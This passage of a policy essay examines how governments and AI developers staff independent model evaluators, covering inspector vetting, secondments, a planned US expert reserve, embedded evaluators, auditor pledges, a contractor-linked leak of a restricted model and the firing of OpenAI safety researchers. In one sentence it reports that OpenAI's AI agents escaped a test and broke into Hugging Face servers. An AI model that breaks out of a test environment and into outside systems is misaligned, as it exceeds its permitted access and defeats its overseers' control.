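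States can also object to individual IAEA inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency sends a state the proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board.

Iran has used this power several times. It barred 38 inspectors in 2007, after the UN imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew permission from about a third of the most experienced inspectors working there. The IAEA accepted that the agreement formally allowed this but said the withdrawal seriously damaged the agency's work.

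Iran could not choose the replacements or edit the agency's reports, so the inspectors kept their formal independence. But the agency lost people who knew the sites, and inspectors elsewhere may have concluded that they could lose an assignment by being too persistent. An AI developer that can reject individual evaluators on security grounds would have the same power. It may sometimes have a good reason, such as an evaluator's recent job at a competitor. A fair agreement could require the developer to give its reason to the evaluating organization, accept a replacement with similar skills, and let the organization publish the number of refusals.

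### Experts on loan to governments

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. A posting lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four. The agency may pay all, some or none of the person's salary.

Companies can't lend staff under the Act, so CAISI could borrow a Stanford biologist but not an OpenAI engineer. A non-profit evaluator could lend staff only after showing that it qualified. The Act lets an agency employ someone quickly, but anyone whose work needs a clearance still has to go through the usual investigation.

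The main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to seconded staff, and one of them makes it a crime to take part in an official matter that affects the finances of one's home employer. A university biologist can usually comply easily, since few AI tests will affect her university's income. An employee of an evaluation organisation would have more trouble if the company whose model she was testing was also paying that organisation. Even people who have cut ties with their employer can face objections, as Collin Burns did at CAISI. According to SecureWorld, the administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, his former employer, over military uses of its models.

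In Britain, a secondee into the civil service stays employed by her home organisation but must declare conflicts of interest and follow the civil service's code of conduct. The rules on taking outside jobs after government service generally don't apply if she returns to that organisation and stays there for two years. This exemption makes sense for a lecturer, but it is a weakness if the home organisation is an AI developer, because she may go straight back with knowledge of how the government tests the developer's competitors.

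Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a standing scheme, Industry 100, for borrowing private-sector experts part-time. The experts need at least Security Check clearance, and their employers keep paying them. A similar scheme for AI evaluation would let a specialist get clearance once and then work on many short tests. It would suit large companies better than small ones, which can't easily pay staff while they work elsewhere.

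AISI also uses secondments, but its careers page mentions them only in a note that benefits may differ. It is unclear how many secondees the institute has, who lends them, or whether any of them work with models that lack safeguards.

#### The planned American reserve

The United States has a more ambitious plan. In NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 2026, the president told the federal personnel office to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the members as "top non-governmental experts".

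According to the White House memorandum, the reserve will support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts" by early October, so it could have met the deadline without recruiting anyone. The memorandum does not specify whether members will be employees, secondees or volunteers, whether they will need clearances, or whether non-citizens can join. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* describes how the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 prompted Washington to recruit and train technical talent on a scale unmatched in peacetime. As described so far, the reserve would only draw on existing experts rather than train new ones.

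It could be very useful for the government to clear reserve members in advance, because a new clearance takes far longer than most evaluations. But the reserve would have to be larger than one might expect, because many members would be busy or have a conflict of interest.

Suppose that an agency needs one outside virologist next week. Each virologist in the reserve has a 30% chance of being free at such short notice and, separately, a 70% chance of having no financial tie to the developer. The chance that a particular member can help is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. With *n* virologists in the reserve, the chance that at least one can help is:

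1 − 0.79ⁿ

| Cleared virologists in the reserve | Chance that at least one can help |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 91% |

The agency would need about ten cleared virologists on its list to be fairly confident of getting one. It could need more, since several developers may release models in the same month and need the same people. Paying members to keep a few weeks free each year would probably help more than adding names to the list.

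### Evaluators inside the developers

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. METR will publish its risk assessments.

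One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, were also placed at OpenAI, where they had deep access for three weeks.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the terms, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a good protection, because a company that removed an embarrassing finding could expect a public complaint.

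More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and have the same access as senior staff who assess similar risks. They accept temporary redactions for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety. They also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Some signatories work for evaluation organisations, including METR and SecureBio, that would gain work if embedding evaluators became more common.

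None of the five conditions deals with vetting, which is surprising because an evaluator with a senior employee's access can do nearly as much harm as a senior employee. If the developer does the vetting, it gains an informal way to keep out people it dislikes. If the evaluator's employer does it, a small non-profit with no counterintelligence staff has to vouch for people whom a foreign intelligence service would be keen to recruit. A neutral third party, such as a government agency, could vet evaluators under NSPM-11, but it might be unwilling to vet a foreign national.

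#### Who pays

Money can compromise an evaluator's independence as easily as redactions can. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

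Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models. In its letter, published the same day as the Accenture announcement, the forum asks companies not to use evaluators with which they have other significant business. Accenture would probably fail that condition. Its testers may still be honest. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but those accountants work under detailed legal rules on independence. Anthropic accepts that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluators' access or reporting.

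METR has fewer commercial ties but many personal ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could end METR's role at any time.

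After Gyges wrote this, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, which answers part of his criticism. His point about ending the role is harder to answer. A bank can't send its government supervisor away after a bad report, but it is unclear what would stop Anthropic from declining to renew METR's placement. The social ties also exist partly because the field is small. People who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often studied, worked or lived with people who build them.

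#### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies now have to find evaluators at the same time. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promised to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether its controls work as intended. The controls cover the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and whether models break into systems they shouldn't. The auditor will send its reports to an independent committee of the company's board.

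On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract but not to train or clear a new team. The companies will probably turn to existing evaluators and consultancies, and several could end up with the same ones. A shared evaluator could accidentally leak know-how between its clients, and it could lose a lot of revenue by offending any of them.

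Much of this work needn't involve hazardous material. An auditor can check whether a company reviewed its safety alerts by reading logs and interviewing staff, without prompting a model about anthrax. If companies separate such checks from CBRN testing, just as they can grade other access by task, many auditors could work with modest vetting, whatever their nationality.

### A contractor and Mythos Preview

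Access through an outside organisation has already gone wrong at least once. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected companies because of its hacking skills. The forum members gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and were still using the model when Bloomberg published the story.

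According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member of the group that leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that the group guessed where the model was located with help from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company.

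Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was probably real, but most of what is known about the group's methods comes from people close to it.

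The contractor's nationality is not public, and it probably made no difference, since a citizen could have shared the same credentials. A background check would not have found much either if the person had no record and only wanted to show friends an exciting new model. Stronger account controls, such as accepting logins only from a laptop that Anthropic had issued and monitored, might have worked better. Anthropic gave METR's staff company laptops six months later.

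*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats the breach as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at Anthropic that spring. In March, the company had also revealed Mythos Preview's existence through a misconfigured website system and accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. So its own systems and staff were not obviously safer than the contractor's.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With six people, it is 0.6%. These odds are invented, but they suggest that a small placement like METR's is much easier to protect than a broad release to partners, even if both groups have passed the same checks.

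### The OpenAI dismissals

Placing evaluators inside a company also affects the employees who talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

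Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

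OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not explain what the three had disclosed, so an outsider can't tell whether it punished useful candour or enforced a reasonable rule. A company does need to stop staff from giving an evaluator customer data or model weights just because the evaluator works on site.

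The dispute could still make evaluators' work harder. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If their colleagues no longer know what they may tell METR, some will tell it as little as possible, and an evaluator with excellent access to computer systems may never hear which ones to examine.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. A better agreement would also protect the host's employees. It could list what they may share without permission, name someone to decide unclear cases within a day, and bar the company from punishing anyone who followed that person's advice. Anthropic has encouraged staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. That helps, but encouragement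 is weaker than a written rule when an employee has to decide whether to mention something embarrassing.

### What borrowing solves and what it moves

Secondment works best for filling gaps in skills. An evaluator may need a virologist for two weeks a year but can't offer her the career that a university can. NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that a company can get even very rare knowledge in a useful form.

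Borrowing staff does less to relieve the clearance shortage. If Los Alamos lends a cleared chemist to CAISI, Los Alamos has one fewer. Such a loan can be worthwhile for a short, important test, but only new clearances increase the total number of cleared people. A reserve that pays for clearances in advance would add to that number, as would clearing university specialists through a scheme like Industry 100. In the United States, both would still be open mostly to citizens.

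Secondment provides skill more easily than trust, because the host has to rely on the home employer's vetting, account security and willingness to report bad news about its own staff. In both Fuchs's case and the Mythos breach, the failure was on the home employer's side, though the two failures were very different. The host can reduce this risk by doing its own checks and supplying its own equipment, but each extra check slows the secondment.

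Vetting can't remove a secondee's divided loyalty, because the arrangement itself creates it. Her next promotion depends on her home employer, and her access depends on the host. This may help when the host is a developer that wants a favourable report, since she doesn't need its approval to keep her job. It is a weakness when her home employer sells services to the host or competes with the companies whose models she tests. Gekker and colleagues offer a modest precedent for handling this. Three of them work for Irregular, and they disclosed, including to the independent reviewers of their work, that some of their recommendations could bring it business.

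Seconded scientists' freedom to publish depends on their contracts. A scientist seconded to AISI or CAISI normally publishes only what the government approves, while METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without the company's approval. A developer may therefore give an outside evaluator more freedom to criticise it than a government gives its seconded experts.

Secondment to government would change little for the Indian virologist. AISI could already hire her for most technical posts, and a loan from a London university would not shorten her wait for Developed Vetting. Nor would university employment make CAISI more likely to show her classified material. A private evaluator in the United States could make better use of her by employing her and placing her with a developer to test biological risks. If export rules allowed this, her access would depend on whether the evaluator, a small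 organisation, would vouch for her and whether the developer would trust its word.
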